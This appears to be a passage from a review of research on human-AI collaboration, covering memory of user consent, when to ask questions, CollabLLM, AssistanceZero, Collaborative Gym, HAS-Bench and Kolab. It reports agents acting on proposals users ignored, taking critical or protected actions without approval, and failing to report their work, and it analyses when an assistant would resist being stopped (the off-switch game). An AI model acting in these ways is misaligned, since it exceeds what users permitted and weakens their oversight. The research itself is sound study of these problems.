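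A simple calculation shows how large such a gap could be. Suppose a model working alone solves a task 90% of the time. Two copies now share the task, and both copies must interpret four details, such as units or starting points, the same way. If each detail matches 95% of the time, independently of the others, all four match about 81% of the time (0.95<sup>4</sup>). The pair then succeeds about 73% of the time (0.90 × 0.81), although each copy is as good at the task as before. Making each copy perfect at the task would raise this only to 81%, while checking the four details and fixing any mismatches would bring it back to 90%.

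Vishwarupe and colleagues argue that the same problem affects people who work with language models, and that better models alone won't solve it. The practitioners they interviewed reduced it by splitting work into smaller stages, so that fewer assumptions had to match at once, and by having the model restate its assumptions before it continued. They also built in ways to undo or contest a step.

### Do agreements survive in memory?

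Many assistants now store notes about their users and consult those notes weeks later. *Knowing the User Is Not Knowing What We Established* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, October 2026) tested whether such notes preserve the difference between what the assistant proposed and what the user agreed to. In the main example, an assistant offers to decline all future sales pitches on the user's behalf. In one version of the conversation the user accepts, and in the other the user moves on without answering. When a pitch arrives weeks later, the assistant should decline it if the user accepted the offer, and otherwise ask.

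In Clark and Brennan's theory, "acceptance" means evidence that the partner has understood. Someone who hears an offer and changes the subject may have understood it without agreeing to it. Showing that someone has given permission to act therefore takes stronger evidence than showing that they have understood.

Chen and colleagues wrote 160 scenarios and placed them in simulated histories of 18 conversations over several months. They tested four small models with four memory systems, with the full history, and with no memory at all. Each scenario had one version in which the user had accepted a proposal and another in which the user had ignored it. An agent got credit only if it acted in the first and asked in the second, so one that always acted or always asked would score zero. The best combination got 23% of these pairs right, while choosing at random between acting and asking would give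 25%. In a second test, the user had accepted a proposal only for certain situations, and the best agent stayed within those limits in 43% of pairs.

The researchers also traced where each error arose:

| What the agent could consult | Lost when writing the memory | Lost when retrieving it | Wrong action with the evidence available | Other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full history | 0% | 0% | 71% | 29% |
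| Mem0 | 28% | 35% | 20% | 17% |
| A-Mem | 5% | 55% | 20% | 20% |
| MemOS | 12% | 24% | 47% | 17% |
| LangMem | 46% | 0% | 31% | 23% |

Better storage is therefore not enough, because agents with the full history made most of their errors despite having the evidence. Storing more can even increase errors. When Chen and colleagues added the text of the assistant's proposals to what the model Qwen received from Mem0, the share of ignored proposals it carried out rose from 26% to 53%. In two complete personal assistants, Hermes and OpenJarvis, 86% to 100% of the ignored proposals that remained in memory were recorded as confirmed information or as facts about the user.

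The proposed remedy, the Grounding Layer, requires no retraining. It records each proposal, who made it, whether the user accepted it and where it applies. Before any consequential action, fixed rules check this record, and also the original conversation if the record might be missing something. With the full history available, DeepSeek's score on accepted and ignored proposals rose from 6% to 56% and Qwen's from 13% to 49%. With LangMem, Qwen's rate of unauthorised actions fell from 44% to 8%.

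This is close to the explicit shared plan that COLLAGEN kept, but covers only permissions. It still leaves about half the pairs wrong. The histories were also artificial, with clear acceptance or none, whereas real users are vaguer. Chen and colleagues estimate that in WildChat, users accept 41.3% of assistants' proposals only implicitly and don't respond to 24.3%, and agents treated these two cases much alike. Larger models might also do better than the four small ones tested.

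### When a question is worth the interruption

Questions take up the user's time and attention, and Shaikh and colleagues warn in both studies that questions may draw out private information. Asking more often also does not guarantee better questions. When they instructed GPT-3.5 in the 2023 study to ask questions where appropriate, its follow-up questions in emotional-support conversations rose from 10.8% to 42.3% of messages, compared with 27.9% for humans, but it still asked for clarification at the wrong moments.

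A long answer that covers every possible meaning takes a language model almost no effort to write, but the user has to read it. Clark's principle concerns the effort of both parties, so an assistant that sends five paragraphs instead of asking a five-word question may increase the total effort.

İnan and colleagues propose that an agent should ask when its uncertainty about what its partner wants exceeds a threshold. That threshold should depend on the stakes. If *p* is the chance that the agent's best guess is wrong, *L* is the loss from acting on a wrong guess, and *c* is the cost of a question that would settle the matter, asking is worthwhile when

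*p* × *L* > *c*.

Suppose answering a question takes the user one minute. If there is a 10% chance that the agent has the wrong time zone, and a missed meeting would waste an hour, going ahead without asking wastes 0.1 × 60 = 6 minutes on average. The agent should ask, as it should whenever the chance of a mistake is above 1/60, or about 2%. Now suppose the user wants a short birthday message, and there is a 50% chance that the agent has misjudged the tone. If the user can fix that in 30 seconds, going ahead wastes only 15 seconds on average, which is less than the minute a question would take. The agent should write the message without asking, even though it is much less certain than it was about the time zone, because a mistake would waste far less time.

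By this inequality, an agent should generally ask before it sends money, deletes files or speaks for the user to someone else, and go ahead with drafts and anything the user can easily undo. For cases in between, it can state its assumption as it acts, so the user can read it in a few seconds and object if they disagree.

The rule works only if the agent's estimate of *p* is reasonable. In the 2 PM example, neither agent saw any ambiguity, so both would have put *p* near zero and neither would have asked. Routinely stating the time zone would still have protected them.

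## CollabLLM and AssistanceZero: learning what the partner wants

An assistant can judge whether a question is worth asking only if it has some idea of what the user might want and how likely each possibility is. Two projects from 2025 trained agents to pursue goals that nobody had told them. CollabLLM is a language model trained in conversations with simulated users, who have something specific in mind but describe it vaguely. AssistanceZero helps a person build a house in the video game Minecraft without seeing the blueprint, and keeps an explicit estimate of what the finished house will look like.

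### Scoring a reply by the conversation that follows

Preference training on single answers discourages questions. Wu, Galley and colleagues (2025), in *CollabLLM*, kept this kind of training but changed the score. Their multiturn-aware reward is the expected quality of the whole conversation after a given reply:

reward(reply) = average of *R*(conversation so far + reply + what follows)

The average covers the different ways the conversation might continue. Real users can't play out thousands of continuations during training, so Wu and colleagues used a user simulator, a language model (GPT-4o-mini) that plays the human. They gave the simulator, but not the assistant, the result the user is supposed to want, such as a complete article. They instructed the simulator to make vague requests at first, misspell some words, occasionally get a fact wrong and mention personal preferences. Microsoft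 Research's blog post *CollabLLM* adds that some randomness in the replies exposes the model to a wider variety of conversations.

The quality *R* of a conversation has three parts:

- **Task success** compares the final result with the one the user wanted. For example, a program has to pass its tests.
- **The length penalty** grows with the number of tokens, the short pieces of text that language models read and write. It is λ × tokens, up to a maximum of 1.
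- **Interactivity** is another language model's rating, from 0 to 1, of how well the assistant engages with the user.

*R* is task success minus the length penalty plus interactivity. Wu and colleagues set λ at 0.0005 for programs and maths problems and at 0.0001 for articles, which vary more in length.

Simulating every conversation to its end would take a lot of computation, so CollabLLM looks only two turns ahead and samples three continuations for each reply. It then ranks different replies to the same message and trains the model to prefer those with higher rewards.

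### When a question beats a draft

In one of Wu and colleagues' examples, a simulated user asks for a function that splits a text file into words. An ordinary model writes one immediately, but its function also converts the text to lower case and removes common words such as "the", which the user never requested. The user objects, but the final program is still wrong. CollabLLM first asks how the user wants to split the text and handle errors, then writes a program that passes every test.

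Some invented numbers show how the reward can favour the question. Suppose the simulator plays out three conversations after each reply, with λ at 0.0005:

| Reply | Conversations ending in a correct program | Average length | Length penalty | Interactivity | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate draft | 1 of 3 | 1,600 tokens | 0.80 | 0.30 | 0.33 − 0.80 + 0.30 = −0.17 |
| Clarifying question | 2 of 3 | 1,200 tokens | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.67 − 0.60 + 0.60 = 0.67 |

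The question would score higher than the draft even without the interactivity rating. A score that covered only the reply itself would not show this, because a question contains no program. In Wu and colleagues' own example, a judge of immediate helpfulness preferred the draft, and a measure of immediate task success gave both replies zero. The multiturn-aware reward was much higher for the question, especially when it covered the next two or three turns.

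The same reward can also encourage needless questions. Suppose the request is clear and the assistant would produce a correct program whether or not it asked a question, but asking adds 200 tokens, which lowers the reward by 0.1. Asking still increases the total reward if it raises the interactivity rating by more than 0.1. Wu and colleagues' interactivity rubric gives its top mark to an assistant that "asks all relevant questions", so a judge might well reward an unnecessary question.

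CollabLLM asked for clarification too often on a test it had not trained for, which used questions about short passages. Some of the questions were ambiguous. In one story, a child visits the zoo with their grandparents and then goes home. "Where did they go when they left?" could refer to leaving the zoo or to the grandparents leaving the child. CollabLLM asked for clarification on 53% of the ambiguous questions and 28% of the clear ones, compared with 15% and 4% for GPT-4o. If asking unnecessarily is as bad as failing to ask when a question is ambiguous, CollabLLM does better than GPT-4o only when more than about 38% of questions are ambiguous.

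### Small gains on hard tasks

Wu and colleagues started from Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model. They tested it on three tasks with simulated users: recreating 100 Medium articles, writing 600 programs and solving 200 hard maths problems. The table compares the original model, the same model with instructions to ask questions, and a version of CollabLLM that kept generating new training conversations as it learned.

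| Measure | Original model | Told to ask questions | CollabLLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Articles: similarity to the original (0–100) | 32.2 | 35.0 | 36.8 |
| Programs: pass rate | 9.3% | 11.0% | 13.0% |
| Maths: correct answers | 11.0% | 12.5% | 16.5% |
| Articles: tokens per conversation | 2,490 | 2,180 | 2,000 |
| Programs: tokens per conversation | 1,590 | 1,510 | 1,310 |
| Maths: tokens per conversation | 3,400 | 2,900 | 2,370 |
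| Articles: interactivity (0–100) | 46.0 | 62.0 | 92.0 |
| Programs: interactivity (0–100) | 22.0 | 33.7 | 52.0 |
| Maths: interactivity (0–100) | 44.0 | 46.0 | 60.0 |

The paper's summary gives an 18.5% improvement in task performance, which is the average of three relative gains over the model told to ask questions: 5% for articles, 18% for programs and 32% for maths. The absolute gains are 1.8, 2 and 4 points. CollabLLM solved 33 maths problems and the model told to ask questions solved 25, a difference that could easily be chance. CollabLLM still got more than four out of five wrong. Much of the reason for the low scores is probably that the model was small and the requests were vague, but the results don't show how much this training would help a stronger model.

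Interactivity rose most, by 46.3% on average, but this is the least informative result because the training rewarded it directly. The shorter conversations are more encouraging because, although the training rewarded brevity too, CollabLLM's results did not get worse. Its questions therefore seem to have saved more text than they added.

### A test with 201 writers

Wu and colleagues then had 201 online workers each write a blog post, a creative piece or a personal statement with one of the three assistants, without knowing which. CollabLLM increased satisfaction by 17.6% and reduced the time people spent by 10.4% compared with the original model. Among its users, 57% rated their document 9 or 10 out of 10, compared with 39% of the original model's users.

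CollabLLM's users needed 15.6% less time than people who worked with the model told to ask questions. One of those people complained that the model "asked me the same questions over and over". This supports Wu and colleagues' view that telling a model to ask questions is a poor substitute for training it to recognize when they help. But CollabLLM also asked some people to repeat things they had already told it.

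The study's design favoured an assistant that asks questions. Participants first made notes about what they wanted to write, then were told to share them gradually instead of pasting them all at once. Someone who could paste in all their notes might have gained less from CollabLLM's questions. Participants also rated the quality of their own documents, so the ratings may partly reflect how pleasant the conversation was.

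Wu and colleagues report no safety test, but say they will assess the trained models thoroughly before releasing them. *DiscoverLLM* (2026), which trains models to explore what users want, includes a small safety check, because such a model might respond to an ambiguous but harmful request by suggesting several ways to fulfil it. On three benchmarks of harmful content and resistance to attacks, two trained models with about 8 billion parameters scored within 1.5 points of the original models. These benchmarks do not measure whether a more inquisitive assistant collects more private information or nudges users towards goals that are easier to satisfy.

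### A shared reward that only the person knows

CollabLLM never has to represent the user's goal explicitly. In *AssistanceZero*, Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) instead had the agent predict the goal and plan around its uncertainty. They built on assistance games, which they trace to papers by Fern and colleagues (2014) and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2016).

An assistance game has two players, a person and an assistant, who share a reward:

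*R*(situation, person's action, assistant's action; *θ*)

*θ* stands for the goal, which the person knows and the assistant does not. The assistant chooses its actions based on what it has seen so far, and tries to maximise the total reward averaged over the goals it considers possible. This is a game of pure common interest, like the meeting in the corridor, except that the assistant doesn't know the payoffs.

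The reward depends on the goal rather than the person's approval, so the assistant would gain nothing by tricking the person into believing that a house was finished. Training on users' approval lacks this protection, as OpenAI's experience with GPT-4o later showed.

### Learning from a broken block and a remark

Suppose the assistant is helping a person build a wall. It estimates a 70% chance that the person wants the wall four blocks high and a 30% chance that they want it three blocks high. It has begun the fourth row when the person breaks one of the blocks in that row.

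The assistant also needs a model of how people behave. Suppose this model puts the chance of the person breaking that block at 20% if they want three rows, and at 1% if they want four, since people sometimes slip. By Bayes' rule, the assistant combines these chances with its earlier probabilities, as the kitchen agent did with the salad and the burger:

- Three rows: 0.30 × 0.20 = 0.060
- Four rows: 0.70 × 0.01 = 0.007

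Dividing by the total gives a probability of 0.060 / 0.067, or about 90%, that the person wants three rows.

The person then says "That's too tall." Suppose there is a 30% chance they would say this if they wanted three rows and a 2% chance if they wanted four. The second chance isn't zero because they might be talking about the door. The products become 0.060 × 0.30 = 0.018 and 0.007 × 0.02 = 0.00014, so the probability that they want three rows rises to about 99%.

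In Laidlaw and colleagues' game, every correct change to the building earns 1 point and every wrong one loses 1. If *p* is the probability that the person wants three rows, removing another block from the fourth row is worth 2*p* − 1 on average. That was −0.4 before the person did anything and 0.79 after they broke the block, so the assistant should remove the rest of the row without waiting for the remark. AssistanceZero did much the same in one game, where it built the walls too tall and, when the person broke a block, broke the other extra ones.

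### Why uncertainty favours asking and accepting correction

In an assistance game, the shared reward leads the assistant to ask when guessing would lose more, on average, than asking, so nobody has to program that rule. Suppose the assistant has not started the fourth row, which would take ten blocks, and asking loses 1 point because it takes the person's time. If there is a 30% chance that the person doesn't want the row, building without asking loses 0.3 × 10 = 3 points on average, so the assistant asks. If the chance is only 5%, the average loss is half a point, so it builds.

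The argument for accepting correction, often called the off-switch game, works the same way. Suppose an assistant is about to delete some old files. It assigns an 80% chance to helping the user by 10 points and a 20% chance to destroying something important, a loss of 30 points.

- Deleting the files without asking is worth 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 30 = 2 points.
- Doing nothing is worth 0.
- Announcing the plan and letting the user stop it is worth 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 0 = 8 points, because the user stops it only when it would do harm.

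If the user knows what they want and can intervene without any downside, letting them decide is never worse than either alternative. The assistant then has no reason to prevent the user from stopping it, because it can learn about the shared goal from the user's objection. Laidlaw and colleagues note that Stuart Russell, one of their co-authors, argued in 2019 that assistance games could be the core of a solution to controlling superintelligent AI.

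### When the argument fails

If the assistant is certain that its action will help, it gains nothing by waiting for permission, and even a small delay makes waiting worse than acting. Acting without permission is harmless if the assistant is right. But an assistant that considers only three-row and four-row walls can't discover that the person doesn't want a wall, and further evidence can make it more confident in one of these wrong goals.

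People also make mistakes. Suppose the user gives the wrong answer about deleting the files with probability *e*, whether or not deletion would help. Letting them decide is worth 0.8 × 10 × (1 − *e*) − 0.2 × 30 × *e*, or 8 − 14*e*. That beats the 2 points from acting alone as long as *e* is below 43%. If the assistant is 98% sure that deletion will help, acting alone is worth 9.2 points and letting the user decide is worth 9.8 − 10.4*e*, which is better only if *e* is below about 6%. Misplaced confidence is therefore dangerous, because the more confident the assistant is, the lower the user's error rate has to be for deferring to look better by the assistant's own estimate.

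A wrong model of the person can have the same effect. If the assistant in the wall example thought people accidentally broke blocks they wanted 10% of the time instead of 1%, the broken block would raise the probability of three rows only to 0.06 / (0.06 + 0.07), or 46%. The assistant would still consider four rows more likely and would expect to gain by putting the block back.

The standard game also fixes the goal at the start. If someone first wants three rows and later decides on four, the assistant will treat their earlier actions as evidence against the new plan. A practical system would have to allow for people changing their minds.

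In an assistance game, the agent calculates whether to accept correction, so its acceptance is only as reliable as the estimates it uses. A designer who needs a dependable way to stop the agent can add a stop command that works whatever the agent believes, provided the agent cannot interfere with it.

### Building houses in Minecraft

Earlier experiments with assistance games involved around ten or fewer possible goals, such as collecting a particular gemstone. Laidlaw and colleagues' building game has more than 10<sup>400</sup>. The players build in a space of 11 by 10 by 10 positions, using ten types of block, including air. The person sees the planned house as a transparent blueprint, while the assistant sees only the construction site and what both players do. The assistant can help with some jobs, such as digging the foundation, while knowing little about the plan, but it needs to know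 a lot to help with decorations.

Laidlaw and colleagues first tried a standard reinforcement-learning method. Early in training, most blocks the assistant placed were wrong, so it learned to build almost nothing. Rewarding it only for its own actions and adding a further incentive to place correct blocks helped slightly. But they warn that rewarding the assistant only for its own actions could be dangerous, because it might learn to prevent the person from acting in order to earn the points itself. The person and the assistant also no longer share a reward under this change, so the argument for accepting correction no longer applies.

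AssistanceZero separates predicting the goal from deciding what to do. It extends AlphaZero, a program that mastered go and chess by planning ahead. AlphaZero knows the rules and can tell who has won, but an assistant knows neither what the person will do next nor which house they want. AssistanceZero therefore learns to predict both:

1. A neural network considers everything the players have done so far. For every position, it estimates the probability of each type of block in the finished house.
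2. The network also predicts the person's next action.
3. A planner uses these predictions to simulate possible sequences of actions, and chooses an action for the assistant that leads to high expected rewards.
4. During training, the program compares the predictions with the real blueprint and the person's real actions, and adjusts the network.

Training needs far more games than people can play, so the person in step 4 is simulated too. Laidlaw and colleagues recorded five people building houses in 18 sessions, with an experienced player assisting in half of the sessions. They used the recordings to compare several models of human behaviour. The table shows how much of a house real people and three of these models finished when building alone.

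| Builder | After 3 minutes | After 10 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Model that only maximises reward | 79% | 99% |
| Model that imitates people | 9% | 41% |
| Model that combines imitation and planning | 26% | 75% |
| Real people | 25% | 80% |

The reward-maximising model built much too fast and predicted individual human actions very poorly. The imitation model predicted actions well, but its small errors built up until it fell behind. The combined model predicted actions almost as well as the imitation model and worked at nearly human speed. It balances imitation against reward much as Cicero's planner does, and Laidlaw and colleagues chose it for training their final assistant.

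The researchers compared AssistanceZero with two alternatives. The first predicts the person's next action and performs it when confident, roughly as autocomplete does. The second takes the first and trains it further to imitate the experienced human assistant, which corresponds to the first stage of training a chatbot. The table gives results with the simulated person on new houses.

| Assistant | Actions by the person | Share of the house built by the assistant |
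|---|---|---|
| None | 245 | – |
| Autocomplete | 240 | 2% |
| Imitation of a human assistant | 241 | 3% |
| AssistanceZero | 179 | 26% |

AssistanceZero saved the simulated person about 27% of their actions. The comparison doesn't show that assistance games are better than the full training that chatbots receive, because Laidlaw and colleagues did not include training on human feedback. They explain that a single action, such as a step to the left, would be hard to rate in isolation.

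### Sixteen people build with AssistanceZero

Sixteen people then each built one house five times. After a practice attempt, they built it alone, with the imitation assistant, with AssistanceZero and with an experienced human player, in varying order. They needed significantly fewer actions with AssistanceZero than alone. They rated the imitation assistant's helpfulness 1.7 out of 5, AssistanceZero's 3.1 and the human's 4.0. Participants were impressed that AssistanceZero learned from corrections, for example by breaking several wrong blocks after a participant had broken one or two.

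AssistanceZero and the expert human differ by 0.9 points, so the paper's later description of a sizeable gap seems more accurate than one caption's description of AssistanceZero as "nearly as helpful."

The players could not talk to each other, so the study did not test whether the assistant would ask good questions. The case for asking still rests on the theory. The study also provides little evidence about resistance to correction, since correcting a misplaced block matters much less than telling an assistant to stop.

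Laidlaw and colleagues suggest applying the method to chatbots by treating messages as actions. One language model would play a person with a hidden task, and another would judge whether the assistant completed it. CollabLLM comes close to this, but its reward also includes interactivity, which may not be part of what the user wants. It also doesn't keep explicit probabilities for different goals, so developers can't inspect its estimate of the user's goal, whereas they can inspect AssistanceZero's block-by-block prediction of the house.

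### Simulated partners and real ones

Both projects depend on simulated people who may behave differently from real ones. CollabLLM instructs its simulated user to avoid small talk and to provide necessary information when the assistant asks for it. A question therefore nearly always gets a useful answer in training, while a real user may ignore it or say "whatever you think". CollabLLM also gives the simulated user the finished article, but many real writers discover what they want only when they read a draft, and a rough draft may help them more than a question.

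Still, both agents also did better than their rivals with real people. The bargaining agents of 2017 and 2018 did not, because they had learned to be stubborn from practice partners that gave in. The rewards may explain the difference. A partner who gives in directly raises a bargaining agent's score, but giving in doesn't make a house match its blueprint or a program pass its tests. A partner who answers too willingly can still teach an assistant to ask too many questions.

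Another problem is that simulated users may be too alike. *CollabBench* (2026) addresses this in two cooperative games, one about fetching household items and one about cooking. Its simulated players are language models with different personalities, and the pipeline that creates them works as follows:

1. Several language models play the games with low, medium or high levels of each of the "Big Five" personality traits: openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism.
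2. A program groups similar behaviour, and a language model summarises each group as a profile that links personality to habits of thought and action. An anxious player, for example, may be indecisive and send many messages.
3. A language model plays according to each profile. Another one checks whether its reasoning fits the personality and its actions fit the reasoning.
4. The best-scoring profiles go to experts for a final check.

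Agents did worse with these varied partners than with the usual uniform ones, needing 9.3% more steps to fetch the household items and scoring 23.1% lower in cooking. *CollabBench* also introduces a training method that rewards progress in the game and, at each step, how well the agent responds to its partner's personality. This training improved average game scores by 19.5% and ratings for helpfulness, trustfulness and empathy by 24.4% over the untrained models.

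The third step checks consistency, not realism. It would remove an anxious player who acts boldly, but if the language models share a stereotype of how anxious people play, every profile based on it could pass. Personality may also be the wrong thing to vary, since in Cohen and colleagues' job negotiations it seemed to matter most only when the candidates were simulated. Rewarding an agent for responding to personality is risky because the agent may earn the reward by reassuring a nervous partner whose plan is wrong.

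Laidlaw and colleagues needed only 18 recorded sessions to build a simulated person who worked at nearly human speed. Chatbot developers have much larger records of real conversations, which they could use to check whether their simulated users answer questions, change their minds and give up as often as real users do. Chen and colleagues found that real users often leave an assistant's proposals unanswered, so a simulator that always responds would give an assistant no practice with this.

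## Collaborative Gym: people and agents in one workspace

*Collaborative Gym* (Shao, Samuel and colleagues, 2024) is a test environment where a person and an agent can talk while they work on the same document or data notebook. Neither CollabLLM, which talks to its user, nor AssistanceZero, which builds alongside its user, does both. An agent here is a language model that can take actions, such as running a search or editing a file. Researchers can use the environment to test whether agents produce better work with a person than alone. It is harder to tell whether the pair does better than whichever of them is better alone.

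### Acting without taking turns

Collaborative Gym lets a person and an agent each act at any time, send several messages in a row, or change something while the other is working, instead of taking turns as they would in an ordinary chat. Some parts of the workspace, such as the text editor, are shared, while others, such as one party's search results, can be private.

Besides taking the actions a task requires, the agent can message its partner or wait for them to continue. An agent that must always choose an action needs the option to wait to leave the next move to the person.

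People can see the screen change, but a program needs a signal. Collaborative Gym therefore sends notifications when:

- a shared part of the workspace changes (to both parties)
- a private part changes (only to the party it belongs to)
- someone sends a message (to the recipient)
- nothing has happened for a set time (to both parties).

The person has something to contribute in each of the three tasks. A travel plan depends on preferences and limits that the person may not mention at first. For a "related work" section, which reviews earlier studies in a research paper, the person usually knows the field. In data analysis, the person knows the subject and the agent writes most of the code.

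Shao and colleagues compared a fully autonomous agent with agents that could also message their partner and wait. After each notification, the most elaborate version first decided whether to work, message its partner or wait, and then wrote the edit or message. The agents ran on GPT-4o, GPT-4 Turbo, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 70B, which all date from 2024, so current agents may do much better.

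### Better work, but more unfinished work

In the first experiments, a user simulator played the person and had information that the agent lacked, such as a budget. The table compares GPT-4o working alone with the two-step GPT-4o agent working with this simulated user. Shao and colleagues scored the quality of only delivered work, from 0 to 1 (shown here as 0 to 100). The last column multiplies quality by the delivery rate, so undelivered work counts as zero.

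| Task | Delivered, alone / with user | Quality, alone / with user | Quality including failures, alone / with user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Travel plan | 87.3% / 73.5% | 59.1 / 66.7 | 51.6 / 49.0 |
| Related work | 96.0% / 97.0% | 58.3 / 65.8 | 56.0 / 63.8 |
| Data analysis | 99.1% / 89.1% | 40.8 / 43.4 | 40.4 / 38.7 |

Working with the user improved the delivered work in all three tasks. In two of them, however, the agent failed to deliver more often, which cancelled out the improvement. Shao and colleagues attribute these failures mainly to agents that ignored the user's messages, asked for the same thing again, or repeated and skipped steps.

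Some models did much better when they decided when to speak in a separate step. Claude 3.5 Sonnet delivered 99.0% of travel plans alone, but only 67.7% with a user when it chose its actions in one step. Adding the separate step raised this to 94.1% and also improved the quality of the plans.

### 150 sessions with real people

Next, 99 people worked with the two-step GPT-4o agent in 150 sessions, 50 for each task. They made sure every session ended with a finished result, then compared that result with what the autonomous agent had produced from their opening request.

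| Task | Preferred the joint result | Satisfaction with the collaboration (1–5) | Balance of initiative (0–1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Travel plan | 86% | 3.78 | 0.88 |
| Related work | 66% | 3.06 | 0.63 |
| Data analysis | 74% | 4.06 | 0.74 |

The last column measures how evenly the partners shared the lead. A language model picked out the messages that directed the work or tried to establish a shared understanding. If the agent sent a share *p* of these messages, the balance is

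*H* = −*p* log<sub>2</sub> *p* − (1 − *p*) log<sub>2</sub>(1 − *p*).

In one travel session the agent sent 5 of 11 such messages, which gives a balance of 0.99. The balance would be 0.81 if the agent sent one in four, and 0 if one partner sent them all. The lower balance for related work fits users' experience, since they had strong views about how to organise the papers and often had to direct the agent step by step.

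Users didn't only give instructions. Between 21% and 32% of their actions changed the workspace directly, most often in the related work task.

People probably preferred the joint results for two reasons besides good teamwork. They were judging work they had helped make, and the autonomous agent knew only what they had written in their opening request. A longer request might have brought some of the same benefit. The comparison also leaves out people working alone, so a skilled analyst might have done as well without the agent.

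Shao and colleagues also tested whether dropping fixed turns helped. They had 20 professionals plan trips and 20 analyse data, and each person worked both with and without turns. In each group, 70% preferred working without turns, and average satisfaction rose from 3.55 to 3.95 for travel and from 3.55 to 4.25 for data. But everyone used the version with turns first, so some of the improvement may have come from practice with the agent.

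### Silence, repetition and unapproved actions

Shao and colleagues then sorted the agents' mistakes into 26 types in five categories. The table shows the percentage of sessions with at least one failure in each category.

| Category | Real users | Simulated users | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Communication | 65% | 80% | The agent finishes a task without telling the user |
| Situational awareness | 40% | 47% | It asks for something the user has already told it |
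| Planning | 39% | 43% | It repeats or leaves out steps |
| Awareness of the environment | 28% | 13% | It doesn't notice that its tools can't do what the user wants |
| Personalisation | 16% | 11% | It follows a rigid template |

With real users, agents failed to report progress or completion in 33% of sessions and acted without first confirming or announcing what they would do in 29%. They failed to ask about an unclear request in only 11%. So they more often failed to tell people about the work than about their own doubts. Klein and colleagues call this problem observability in their list of ten challenges. An interface that displays every action would fix some of this without a better model. It would not have helped in one session where the agent kept running into the same coding error and failed to use the person's suggestions.

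The same types of failure tended to be common with real and simulated users (the rank correlation was 0.80). But a developer who tested only with simulated users would have underestimated two problems. Agents misjudged whether a request was feasible in 13% of real sessions and 3% of simulated ones, and they took critical actions without approval in 18% of real sessions and 8% of simulated ones.

### HAS-Bench: how much should the person take part?

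*HAS-BENCH* (Wu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) varies how much the person takes part, using five levels that range from an agent working alone to a person who does the work and calls on the agent for help. Its 397 tasks cover customer service for shops, telecoms and airlines, as well as coding, research and bargaining.

The main comparison is between full automation and equal partnership, in which the person and the agent go back and forth. GPT-4.1 simulated the person. The table shows how the percentage of tasks solved changed when the simulated person took part.

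| Model | Average over six fields | Best field | Worst field |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | +16.9 | Research, +53.3 | Airline, −6.5 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | +13.7 | Research, +33.3 | Bargaining, 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | +8.9 | Coding, +26.1 | Research and bargaining, 0 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | +2.5 | Retail, +13.8 | Airline, −6.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | −0.2 | None | Retail, −1.1 |

An agent seems to need a certain level of ability before a person's help is useful. In coding, people accounted for 41% of the steps with Llama, the weakest model, but their help didn't increase the number of tasks it solved. Agents above that level could still fail. Claude Sonnet 4 nearly always submitted a research proposal, but none passed, and this combination of model and field had the least consultation with the person. GPT-4.1 both played the person and judged the results, so it may have had an advantage as an agent.

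Wu and colleagues also distinguished three kinds of participation. Clarification supplies missing information before the agent commits itself, feedback corrects a draft or partial result, and control lets the person approve or stop an action. They tested GPT-4.1 with each kind separately and with all three together. Most rows show the percentage of tasks solved among those the agent had failed on its own. The permission row shows how often the agent avoided taking a protected action without approval.

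| Difficulty in the task | Clarification | Feedback | Control | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The person has information the agent needs | 48% | 44% | 33% | 44% |
| The task has a hidden requirement | 29% | 17% | 21% | 21% |
| The action needs permission | 51% | 54% | 100% | 97% |
| Several people want different things | 18% | 35% | 15% | 24% |
| The work needs repeated checking | 14% | 31% | 17% | 24% |
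| The goal changes along the way | 22% | 33% | 11% | 44% |

One well-chosen kind of participation did at least as well as all three together, except when the goal changed. Some groups of tasks are small (the goal changed in only 18), so small differences mean little. The result for permission is clearer, since an agent that could ask questions but could not request approval took a protected action without permission in about half the tasks.

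When the simulated person was more involved, volunteering information at a fixed point instead of mostly responding to the agent, GPT-4.1 solved 63.5% of coding tasks, up from 52.2%, and 70.0% of research tasks, up from 66.7%. Across the two fields, the agent solved 27 tasks it had failed in the equal partnership, but failed 13 it had solved there. In those 13, the information came too early, or repeated what the agent already knew and distracted it.

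The simulated person's style also affected the success rate. When the tasks, permissions and information stayed the same, changing the style moved the rate by up to 63 points in bargaining but by less than 3 in telecoms.

These results come from older models and simulated people. Many tasks also hide necessary information from the agent, which guarantees that the person adds some value. HAS-Bench is therefore more useful for learning which kind of help works in which situation than for predicting how much a real person would add.

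### Kolab: what professionals do with an agent's work

Real jobs last longer and involve more software than these tests. In *KOLAB*, Hayati, Setiani and colleagues (2026) recorded 115 hours of 50 professionals from 40 occupations working on problems from their own jobs, mainly with Claude. Each did two sessions of about an hour.

Professionals did much of their work on the agent's contributions outside the chat. For example, an architect asked Claude for a floor plan, then rebuilt it in design software, keeping the zoning but fixing how people would move between the lobby and storage. Of the 692 agent contributions in the dataset, professionals used 65.9% unchanged, modified 19.1% and rejected 15.0%. In legal work, they modified 41%.

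Hayati and colleagues tested whether an agent could foresee how a person would respond to its work. If it expected a rejection, it could ask a question first. They showed models video up to the moment the agent delivered its work and had them predict what the person would do. They scored the predictions with F1, which combines how often a prediction is right with how many of the real cases it catches, and averaged the scores over the three outcomes. Always predicting that the person will use the work unchanged scores 0.27.

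GPT-6 Astra scored 0.51 and Claude Opus 5.5 scored 0.49, while the older Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 0.39. GPT-6 Astra predicted only about half the cases because of cost. All three models were poor at predicting rejection. Gemini 3.1 Pro, for example, expected people to use 71% of the work they rejected. Showing the models more of the earlier work did not reliably help.

The models were no better at judging how satisfied people were. Always guessing the top rating, 5, was off by 0.68 points on average, and no model did better. Gemini 3.1 Pro came close, at 0.69, but only because it gave nearly everything a high rating. It predicted 4.83 on average for steps that people rated 1, and 4.95 for steps they rated 5. GPT-6 Astra was best at telling better collaboration from worse, but its ratings correlated only modestly with people's (0.38).

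Newer models therefore appear somewhat better at predicting how people will use an agent's work. This does not show that stronger models make better partners, because the test only gave the models recordings. Testing this would require giving similar people different models and comparing the work and the collaboration. HAS-Bench compared models as partners, but with simulated people.

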